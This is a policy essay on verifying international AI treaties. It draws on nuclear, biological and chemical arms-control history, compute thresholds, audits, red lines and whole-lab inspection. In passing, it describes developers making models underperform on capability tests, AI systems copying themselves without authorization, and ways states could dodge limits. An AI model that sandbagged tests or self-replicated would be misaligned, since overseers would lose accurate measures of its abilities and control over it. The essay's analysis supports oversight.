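The Nixon and Ford administrations considered accuracy to within a factor of two good enough, reasoning that they would detect sustained cheating and that a single hidden violation would bring little military benefit. The Reagan administration judged the same stated accuracy inadequate, although the instruments had not become worse.

The government's view of test limits had changed. The Reagan administration opposed further restrictions, and van der Vink and Paine argue that officials used the uncertainty to delay a complete ban. They quote a former Pentagon official who wrote, soon after leaving the administration, that some colleagues valued CORRTEX because debating it used up time. The cable could measure announced tests but could not find secret ones, so it would not help enforce a complete ban.

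The Office of Technology Assessment concludes more generally that calling a treaty verifiable or unverifiable requires a value judgment. A government has to weigh the treaty's benefits against the likelihood and consequences of undetected cheating. Officials who agree on every measurement can therefore disagree on whether to sign. The drafters of an AI treaty can calculate how often a check would miss a forbidden training run, but the acceptable miss rate depends on how dangerous that run would be and what would happen without a treaty.

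Drafters can still prevent some errors in that judgment. The 1974 treaty required both sides to exchange geological data and the yields of past tests, which would have improved the site correction, but only after ratification. Some US senators hesitated to ratify the treaty because they doubted the yield estimates, so the data exchange that could have reduced their doubts didn't happen until 1988. The parties to an AI treaty could avoid this problem by testing their meters on known training runs in both countries before the limits take effect.

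By the time the Senate approved the treaty in 1990, the two governments had spent years arguing over a yield limit that was becoming less relevant to the danger. High-yield tests mattered less because missiles had become more accurate and scientists could better predict large yields from smaller tests.

### Banning a purpose

A treaty can also ban things by their purpose, without counting anything. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans microbes and toxins of types and in quantities that peaceful purposes can't justify. This rule follows the danger closely, because the same microbe can be used in a vaccine factory or a weapons program. But an inspector would have to establish why someone had the microbe, and the convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons program, which Russia acknowledged in 1992.

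The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 combines a ban based on purpose with requirements that inspectors can verify. It forbids the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, and it also requires states to declare certain listed chemicals and allow inspectors to visit the sites that produce them. Chemical companies pressed for limits on the inspections to protect their trade secrets.

The general ban and the inspected lists make up for each other's gaps. In 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Novichoks weren't on the lists, but the general ban already made it illegal to use one as a weapon. The parties added these agents to the lists in 2019, their first change to the lists since the convention took effect in 1997. An AI treaty could similarly ban certain uses and inspect a list of sites or models, but its parties couldn't wait 22 years to revise the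 list.

### Do more dangerous weapons get stronger checks?

If states accepted inspections in proportion to danger, fear of advanced AI might be enough to open data centers to inspectors. Researchers tested the general idea at a two-day event that the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament, at Uppsala University, held in April 2026. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The score combines six features:

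- the number of ways to check compliance
- the depth of inspectors' access
- the inspectors' independence
- whether inspections happen automatically
- provisions for national monitoring, such as by satellite
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points higher on average than those on low-risk weapons. But individual agreements varied much more than that.

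| Agreement | Subject | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons | 58.69 |
| New START | US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | US and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | 53.74 |
| JCPOA | Iran's nuclear program | 48.82 |
| Open Skies | Observation flights over members' territory | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Germ and toxin weapons | 18.82 |
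| Antarctic Treaty | Military activity in Antarctica | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | Nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 13.82 |

Wan and colleagues attribute the exceptions to politics. The United States and the Soviet Union had equal reason and ability to demand inspections of each other, whereas treaties with many members tend to have weaker checks even for equally dangerous weapons. The Iran agreement doesn't fit this explanation well, because it scores almost as high as the superpower treaties even though inspectors checked only Iran. Iran accepted the inspections in return for relief from sanctions, so bargaining power may have mattered more than symmetry.

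The scores measure what inspectors may do, not whether they would catch a cheater. They also depend on weights that Wan and colleagues chose, which favor the number of methods and the depth of access. The low score for biological weapons doesn't depend much on the weights, since the convention has no inspection system to score. States can agree that a weapon is terrible and still not let inspectors in. For AI, Wan and colleagues expect reporting rules and checks triggered by specified events to be more feasible than deep access to models and training data.

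### When military and civilian uses look alike

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe examine 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, and argue that two features affect how hard it is to agree on limits. The first is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. If they look alike, inspectors need closer access. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If it is widely used, close access reveals many unrelated secrets. Agreement is hardest when a technology is both hard to distinguish and widely used, a combination they call the "dead zone".

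The first problem can disappear, as it did with long-range rockets. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles but wanted extensive inspections, because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles were in hardened silos, while larger space rockets flew from well-known launch centers, so the United States stopped asking for inspections. This made SALT I possible.

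Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armed forces and businesses relied on satellites. A nuclear energy program also looks much like a weapons program in its early stages, but nuclear energy has few uses, so states could admit inspectors without exposing the rest of their armed forces.

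Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and expect that efforts to control it will face insurmountable problems. They suggest that states regulate behavior instead, although states would then discover a violation only after the damage was done.

Their evidence gives reason for caution, but it doesn't settle the matter for a treaty on frontier AI. Only five of their cases fall in the dead zone, and one of those, biotechnology, produced a treaty, though without verification. They also left out components such as microprocessors, because a component isn't a weapon by itself. They expect that including such technologies would have strengthened their result, since no treaty limits them, but acknowledge that states had little reason to seek one.

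A cap on training compute also avoids part of the problem because it applies to both civilian and military runs, so inspectors don't have to tell them apart. They would still have to distinguish training from inference, but limiting the data flow between pods of chips would make training and inference sites physically different, much as missile silos came to differ from space launch centers. Inspections could still expose secrets, because AI chips are used in so much of the economy and, increasingly, by the armed forces.

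### How much faster AI changes

In the nuclear cases, the link between the count and the danger took years to weaken. Norris and Cochran's figures imply that Soviet strategic warheads grew by about 11 percent a year from 1972 to 1985, or almost fourfold in 13 years. If the compute needed for a given AI capability falls threefold a year, it falls by the same factor in about 15 months. If it falls tenfold a year, that takes seven months.

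The SALT I talks lasted two and a half years. In that time, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 16-fold at the slower rate and more than 300-fold at the faster one. Negotiators who settled on a FLOP limit at the start of such talks would have to replace it before they signed. They would do better to agree first on how to revise the limit and to choose the initial number at the end of the talks.

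The Office of Technology Assessment suggested lowering the limit on nuclear tests in stages. The parties would start at a level they could already monitor, such as 10 kilotons, build a better monitoring network, and reduce the limit as they gained confidence in it. An AI treaty could start the same way, but it might have to lower its limit before the monitoring was ready, because training methods would keep improving.

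An AI training run also sends no signal abroad comparable to the seismic waves from a large underground explosion. Instruments around the world detect those waves, so governments had independent evidence to argue about even without inspectors. For a training run, most of the evidence comes from equipment that the suspected state controls.

Daley adds that some nuclear treaties rested partly on each side's acceptance that it could not escape the other's weapons. But if a lead in AI could give one country a lasting monopoly, the leader would have much less reason to accept limits or even to give warning of its progress. Better AI could also make inspections harder to negotiate, because the tools that help an inspector find a violation in a data center's records can extract more secrets from them. A state may respond by handing over fewer records.

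## How far published AI proposals accept indirect measures

Published proposals for AI treaties differ on what negotiators should settle first. Many start from a compute threshold because inspectors can check it, and accept that compute is only a rough measure of danger. Others use the threshold to choose which models auditors examine. Red-line proposals start from behavior that should be prohibited and leave how to check for it until later.

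### Compute as an admitted substitute

Scher and Thiergart write that states might ideally restrict dangerous development and deployment directly rather than through a compute cap, perhaps by requiring international approval of a safety case. MIRI defines a safety case as a structured, well-evidenced argument that a particular use of AI is safe. Such requirements are common for airlines, oil and gas, and medical devices.

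Scher and Thiergart set the idea aside because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to discuss it in detail. They analyze a threshold on pretraining compute instead, partly because a simple threshold makes verification methods easier to explain. Their choice is therefore not evidence that a treaty should use such a threshold. They also accept that future agreements may have to cover post-training or inference.

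A FLOP limit that replaces a safety case does not account for how people use the model. A company that guards its model closely faces the same limit as one that publishes the weights. But a FLOP limit needs much less monitoring. To confirm that a developer was following its safety case, inspectors would have to know about every running copy of the model. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data center, which inspectors could then watch closely.

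In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) argue more firmly for regulating compute. They propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would stop anyone from training above a compute threshold. The controls include chips with built-in FLOP caps, licenses that expire, a global chip registry and limits on chip production. They call compute a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy" for risk.

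The main reason these proposals give for accepting compute limits as an indirect measure is that tests for dangerous capabilities find only the dangers testers have thought of. Unlike a list of banned capabilities, a limit on compute also applies to abilities nobody has thought to test. This helps most if the worry is surprises from much larger models, and little if it is a known danger, such as help with making a virus.

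Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that better training methods would soon make any fixed compute threshold outdated. They would have an expert panel revise it using broad capability tests. If a developer matched the best earlier score with less compute, the panel would lower the threshold. For example, if the limit were 10²⁵ FLOP and a new model matched the best one trained at that scale with only 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the panel might cut the limit to a quarter of its previous value. Al Ramiah and colleagues would add a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise, but they don't specify which tests to use.

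The panel would always be late, since it could learn of a better method only after a developer had trained a model with it and been open about it. A state that found a better method in secret could keep using it under the old threshold, and a developer that wanted a higher threshold could make its models do badly on the tests. The proposal therefore still relies on capability tests to keep its trigger meaningful, even though it rejects them as the trigger itself.

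The unit of a compute threshold matters as well as its size. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention two figures that proposals cite, 10²⁰ FLOP per second for a cluster and 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run. A cluster of about 100,000 H100s has a speed of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, and at 40 percent utilization it would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days. A treaty that limited only cluster speed would therefore not limit the total compute used in a training run, which is the larger danger.

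Daley would use the same proxy only to trigger disclosure and monitoring. Under Daley's example agreement, the United States and China would declare every training run above a set size in advance and let the other side monitor it. Each would get warning of what the other was doing, but neither would have to stop. An inaccurate threshold would do less damage than it would in a ban, because the developer of a harmless run above it would have to do some paperwork and give up some secrecy but could still go ahead. The drawback is that the agreement would not stop dangerous runs either.

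### How far apart the proposed numbers are

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found that people who fear the same dangers choose different compute limits. This suggests that compute is not closely tied to danger. The lowest threshold, from Miotti and Wasil, is 10²¹ FLOP. Bilge proposes 10²³, Trager and colleagues 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵. The table shows how long two sizes of cluster would take to reach each threshold at 40 percent utilization.

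| Proposal | Threshold | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ FLOP | 2 days | 42 minutes |
| Bilge | 10²³ FLOP | 6 months | 3 days |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years | 1 month |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ FLOP | 50 years | 9 to 10 months |

The highest threshold is 10,000 times the lowest. That gap equals four years of progress if training efficiency improves tenfold a year, or more than eight years if it improves threefold. Some of the disagreement arises because the thresholds do different things, and a rule that triggers oversight can start lower than a ban, but nobody has a measurement that could settle the rest.

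The compute threshold also determines how intrusive the treaty has to be. A single H100 could reach 10²¹ FLOP in about a month, so inspectors enforcing that threshold would have to account for individual chips in offices and universities. At 10²⁵ FLOP, they could ignore small clusters for several years.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a text meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, describes its thresholds as guesses that need more study. Its notes suggest that such numbers might not belong in the treaty. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons similarly left inspection details to separate agreements between each country and the IAEA. Keeping the numbers outside the treaty would make them easier to replace, but a government would have to sign before it knew how strict they would be.

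Miotti and Wasil would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. With a tenfold yearly improvement, the threshold would be only a tenth as strict by the next annual meeting. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the MIRI agreement, try to slow that loss by restricting research, but they too acknowledge that new methods could make their agreement less effective.

Some proposals add a higher threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could train models. Miotti and Wasil would set it at 10²⁴ FLOP. Bilge would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint laboratory and ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, a paper from the Oxford group AIGI, supports such a monopoly. It argues that verified limits on each country would address more risks than a regime that only stops AI from spreading,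 but that the problems with such limits may have no technical solution. Monitoring a monopoly would be less invasive, though a monopoly might reduce national sovereignty.

A joint laboratory removes the need to compare what rival national laboratories are doing, but inspectors still need a proxy to determine which work belongs there and to find anyone doing it elsewhere. The same paper finds no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. This lack of precedent counts against a monopoly as much as against the other options.

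### A threshold that starts an audit

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, in which compute has a smaller role. Developers may cross the compute threshold, but they must then let auditors examine the model and the company's information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test AI) could pause development if the auditors found unacceptable risks.

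Scholefield and colleagues chose this design because states could start parts of it immediately and change others as research improved. Compute is only a filter, so a model that crosses the threshold but proves harmless can continue.

They concede that the tests behind the decision are immature, and cite AISI's view that current evaluations can't certify a system as safe. The treaty therefore needs a rule for inconclusive audits, which may be the majority.

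Published proposals differ on who should bear the burden of proof. Righetti reasons that a model that fails a test of dangerous skills is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. Righetti therefore wants tests that would persuade a skeptical official, such as a randomized trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a bioweapon. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to provide positive evidence that a model is safe.

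When tests are weak, the choice of who has the burden of proof decides most cases before the audit begins. Nearly every model will be allowed to continue if the institutes have to prove danger, while nearly every model will be stopped if developers have to prove safety, because no available test can prove that a model is safe. Righetti's reasoning about failed tests also assumes that the developer wants the model to perform as well as it can, which may not be true under a treaty.

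A treaty's drafters also have to decide whose auditors to accept. Few countries would trust a rival's national institute to judge that rival's own companies. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, the Chinese scholar Dong complains that outsiders can't tell whether a developer assessed its own model or worked with outside institutions. Dong adds that the assessments rely mainly on standards that American institutions wrote for American products. A favorable report from an American institute would do little to reassure someone with this view. Teams of auditors from rival countries could help, but developers would again have to show secrets to a rival.

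The conditional treaty requires audits only for models above the compute threshold. These audits correct for harmless models that the threshold catches, but not for dangerous models that it misses.

### Naming the forbidden behavior

A red line is something that AI systems must never do or that people must never do with them. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives the examples of AI systems copying themselves without authorization, breaking into computers, and enabling the development of weapons of mass destruction. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, has also called for them (Stanciuc, 2026).

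Limits on harmful AI behavior track the danger much more closely than limits on chips or FLOP, and they don't go out of date when training becomes more efficient. A model that hacks into hospital systems violates such a limit however little compute its developer used. States that can't agree on how fast AI should advance may still agree that nobody should let a model do this.

Segerie, one of the campaign's organizers, told an online critic that the call was intentionally broad and that the exact wording "must emerge from a dedicated negotiation". Segerie also conceded that some red lines are "pretty useless" and that others might do more harm than good. The exchange concerned a proposal at the UN Security Council that AI should never lower the barriers to acquiring prohibited weapons, which, read literally, would forbid a good AI chemistry tutor. Segerie had not been advocating that proposal.

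The World Economic Forum's examples of red lines also need more precise definitions. A government could authorize its own army's software to copy itself or break into computers, so "unauthorized" needs a definition that doesn't depend on that government's permission. A red line against "enabling" a weapon needs a measure of how much help is too much. Adding that measure would turn the red line into a capability threshold, with the same testing problems as any other.

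The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of meetings between scientists called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), would require developers to show that their systems won't cross its red lines. It lists rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs as ways to do so. Inspectors have no established way to judge whether a frontier model meets this high standard. Although scientists can prove properties of small programs, nobody has proved that a frontier model will never help with a weapon.

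Developers could also design AI systems to follow shared principles, such as refusing to help violate international agreements. Scher and Thiergart, who suggest this, think it is probably feasible for 2024 systems after a few years of work but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. Inspectors would have to confirm that every important copy had been trained this way, and a state that held the weights could try to undo the training.

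A year after the Global Call, its supporters had moved toward something more measurable. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) asks governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI, until developers can do it safely. It objects that companies currently "set, measure, and judge their own limits", and says governments should use those limits to establish a common, independently verified threshold. Anterola and colleagues' fivefold rule on the speed of progress is an early attempt at such a threshold.

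The statement also asks for auditors who choose the scope of their own tests and can publish the results. On September 24, 2026, about three months before the Global Call's deadline, signatories of the call were still urging governments to start negotiating thresholds and an authority to verify them. More than 27 heads of state and government had signed a separate call that week for AI to remain under human control.

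### The US–China understanding on military decisions

The most prominent recent example of agreeing on an outcome first is the understanding President Trump and President Xi reportedly reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 that military AI decisions should involve humans. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced it in a television interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He called the understanding one of the trip's major achievements and said that competition over AI would not affect it.

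Bessent's short account contains two different rules: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first rule is broader and would cover a drone that picks a single target or software that sends out supply trucks, while the second might cover neither. The headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) suggests that there is an understanding but no account of how it will work.

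The object is highly relevant to one danger, that machines might start or escalate a war by themselves. But an outsider can check almost none of it, since the evidence would be inside command centers. A log would show at most that a person pressed a button, not whether that person had ten minutes to think or two seconds, or could realistically have refused.

The understanding may still be useful. It does not require either side to reveal secrets, and officials could later use it as a basis for negotiating narrower commitments, such as keeping AI out of a particular launch procedure. Until they do, neither government could easily show that the other had violated it, because Bessent's wording does not make clear what would count as a violation.

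### Turning goals into claims

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published days after the Shenzhen meeting, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how to turn an AI governance goal into concrete claims that someone can check. They discuss verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and treat these methods as complementary. They concede that the methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and talks with governments and industry.

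Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives the example of a claim that a set of chips is being used for inference and not for training. A negotiator might want to prevent either country from secretly building a much stronger model. The claim about the chips serves that goal, and inspectors could check it through limits on data flow or records of the work.

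A claim that chips run only inference could be true and the treaty could still miss its goal, because inference can help to build the next model. A drafter would have to add claims about where the output goes and what the models are working on. Each added claim would bring the treaty closer to its goal but also reveal more of what the developer is doing.

Baker and colleagues warn that inspectors can verify compliance with a rule that misses its purpose. They apply this warning to scores on risk tests as well as to limits on training operations. Regulating something more closely tied to risk therefore reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

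Writing the goal beside each claim shows the gap between them, which a FLOP limit alone doesn't. It can also distort the negotiations, because officials may keep the goals they can check well and drop the others, even if those matter more.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, focus on the process of development and deployment, which they think governments can constrain in ways that auditors can verify. An inspector can determine whether a company ran a required test or obtained an approval before release. Completing these steps is evidence of care but doesn't prove that the product is safe.

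### Access in place of a proxy

Much of the dependence on proxies comes from secrecy. If inspectors could read everything inside an AI company, they would have less need to infer danger from its chips. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes nearly that much access, which it calls whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies, with read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use.

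The proposal needs little new technology, because companies already keep most of the records it relies on. According to AI Frontiers, most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data and help with automation. Inspectors could use AI agents to search the records for possible violations and then question the staff. To enforce a ban on automated AI research, they could start with the computing jobs that used the most compute and ask what each was for. To limit post-training, they could look at which skills the training data was meant to teach.

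Inspections would cover many of the activities that a FLOP count misses, but they would also let each country's main competitor see inside its companies. AI Frontiers argues that inspections would expose little that doesn't already leak, because employees change jobs, companies publish research, and spies steal much of the rest.

That reply is too optimistic, because a spy usually gets fragments, while an inspector with access to the code would get the whole working method. The company that is ahead would also reveal more than it learned. AI Frontiers points out that American and Russian inspectors once counted warheads by hand, but counting warheads doesn't teach anyone how to build one.

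Whole-lab inspection still relies on a proxy to detect projects outside the known companies. Inspectors inside those companies wouldn't find a secret military project, so AI Frontiers proposes tracking chip production and sales, comparing the total with what the companies declare, and looking for unexplained data centers. The chip count would then be used only to tell whether there were other sites to inspect, so it would no longer have to measure danger.

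### Three tests

Examples make the differences clearer. In the first, a government takes about a month to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 undeclared H100s.

In another case, a developer lawfully trains a small model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, below a limit of 10²⁴, and later teaches it advanced hacking. The later training takes 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or nine days on 16 H100s. In the last case, criminals download an existing model and use it to attack hospitals.

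| Approach | Secret large run | Small model with later training | Criminal use of a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap with a chip registry | Before the run, if inspectors notice missing chips. Otherwise during or after it, through intelligence. | Never, because the later training stays under the limits. | Never, because the treaty allows people to run existing models. |
| Compute threshold with audits | As with a cap. Auditors can't start until somebody finds the run. | Never, unless the treaty also requires audits after small changes. | Not the crime itself. An audit before release might have kept the weights private. |
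| Red lines without inspections | When the model's behavior becomes visible or an insider talks. | When somebody tests the model or uses it for an attack. | After the attack, if investigators can trace it. |
| Checkable claims | During the run or soon after, but only on chips that the claims cover. | At the next capability test, if the claims cover this model. | Probably after the attack, since the criminals make no claims. |
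| Whole-lab inspection with chip tracking | Within days at an inspected company. Elsewhere, only through missing chips or intelligence. | During the later training, if an inspected company does it. | After the attack, because the criminals run their own copy. |

The cap works best against a secret training run, the case its supporters designed it for. Even then, timing matters as much as detection, because late detection, in Daley's words, "provides information, not a warning". Inspectors who discover a four-week run after two weeks still have time to stop it, but after two months they are too late.

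Daley would require evidence during training, a fast procedure for challenging a suspicious site, and penalties that increase in steps, such as extra inspections or the loss of market access. Baker and colleagues add that a treaty could make refusing to cooperate a violation in itself. Inspectors who were denied access to a site could then act without first proving what was inside.

The small model is the hardest case for any rule based on size. Baker and colleagues' methods are for work on thousands of chips over several months, and this training takes 16 chips nine days. Adding up successive training runs wouldn't help, because the total is still only 5.05 × 10²³ FLOP. A lower limit would catch this model but also a great many harmless ones. Inspectors inside a major company would probably notice the training, but a small laboratory could do the same work unobserved.

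None of the approaches catches the criminals before the attack, because their model already exists and they need no permission to run it. A treaty can influence this case only when a developer decides whether to publish the weights. A threshold that triggers an audit has an advantage over a plain cap here, because auditors could require safeguards or forbid publication. It has no such advantage for models that are already public or too small to trigger an audit.

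Broad access does best in the table, but the table assumes that states adopt each approach in full. Governments seem least likely to accept whole-lab inspection. If they refuse it, a compute threshold that both governments would sign may detect more in practice.

### Accepting a proxy and the risk of false confidence

The best argument for accepting a proxy is that inspectors can check it now. A large training run needs chips, power and coordination, and leaves evidence before the model is finished. Daley thinks this makes it defensible for a treaty to regulate compute in the near term, though not permanently. A red line describes the danger better, but inspectors often have nothing to look for until somebody has crossed it.

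A compute limit can also work without anyone knowing exactly which capability is dangerous. If it slows the largest projects, researchers gain time to develop better measures, and MIRI suggests that evaluations might catch up if an agreement slowed frontier progress. On this view, states accept compute as a proxy so that they can later replace it. This defense fails if they never replace it, or if algorithmic progress ends the slowdown before better measures are ready.

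The most serious objection is that compliance can make governments feel safer than they are. Developers could move dangerous work below the limit while inspectors truthfully reported each year that nobody had exceeded it. Officials who relied on the reports might postpone defenses against cyberattacks, reduce intelligence work or reject other rules as unnecessary.

How much reassurance a clean report should give depends on two things: how often dangerous projects break the limit and how often inspectors catch those that do. If there are no false alarms, the chance that a dangerous project exists despite a clean report is

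p × (1 − c × d) ÷ [p × (1 − c × d) + (1 − p)],

where p is the chance of such a project before the inspection, c is the share of dangerous projects that would break the limit, and d is the share of violations that inspectors catch.

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 10 percent and inspectors catch 90 percent of violations.

| Dangerous projects that break the limit | Violations caught | Chance of a dangerous project after a clean report |
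|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 90% | 8.4% |
| 20% | 100% | 8.2% |

A clean report is reassuring when the treaty is new and most dangerous projects need a large training run, but much less so a few years later, after training has become more efficient. A government that still took it to mean a 3 percent risk would underestimate the danger almost threefold. Perfect inspections would barely help, because most of the remaining danger comes from projects that comply with the treaty.

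It is less certain how far real governments would be misled. American planners kept worrying about Soviet warheads even though the Soviet Union respected its launcher limits. The United States and China have intelligence services and AI experts, so they would probably notice that methods were improving. Legislators, the public and smaller countries seem more likely to be falsely confident, because they may hear only that everyone is complying.

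The objection is therefore weaker against Daley's advance declarations, which are meant only to give warning of large runs, than against a ban that governments present as protection from superintelligence. It is also weaker if inspectors report on compliance and publish a current estimate of c, which is how much dangerous work would still need a run above the limit. They would have to base that estimate on capability tests and their knowledge of new training methods, and a state that had found a better method would have a strong reason to hide it.
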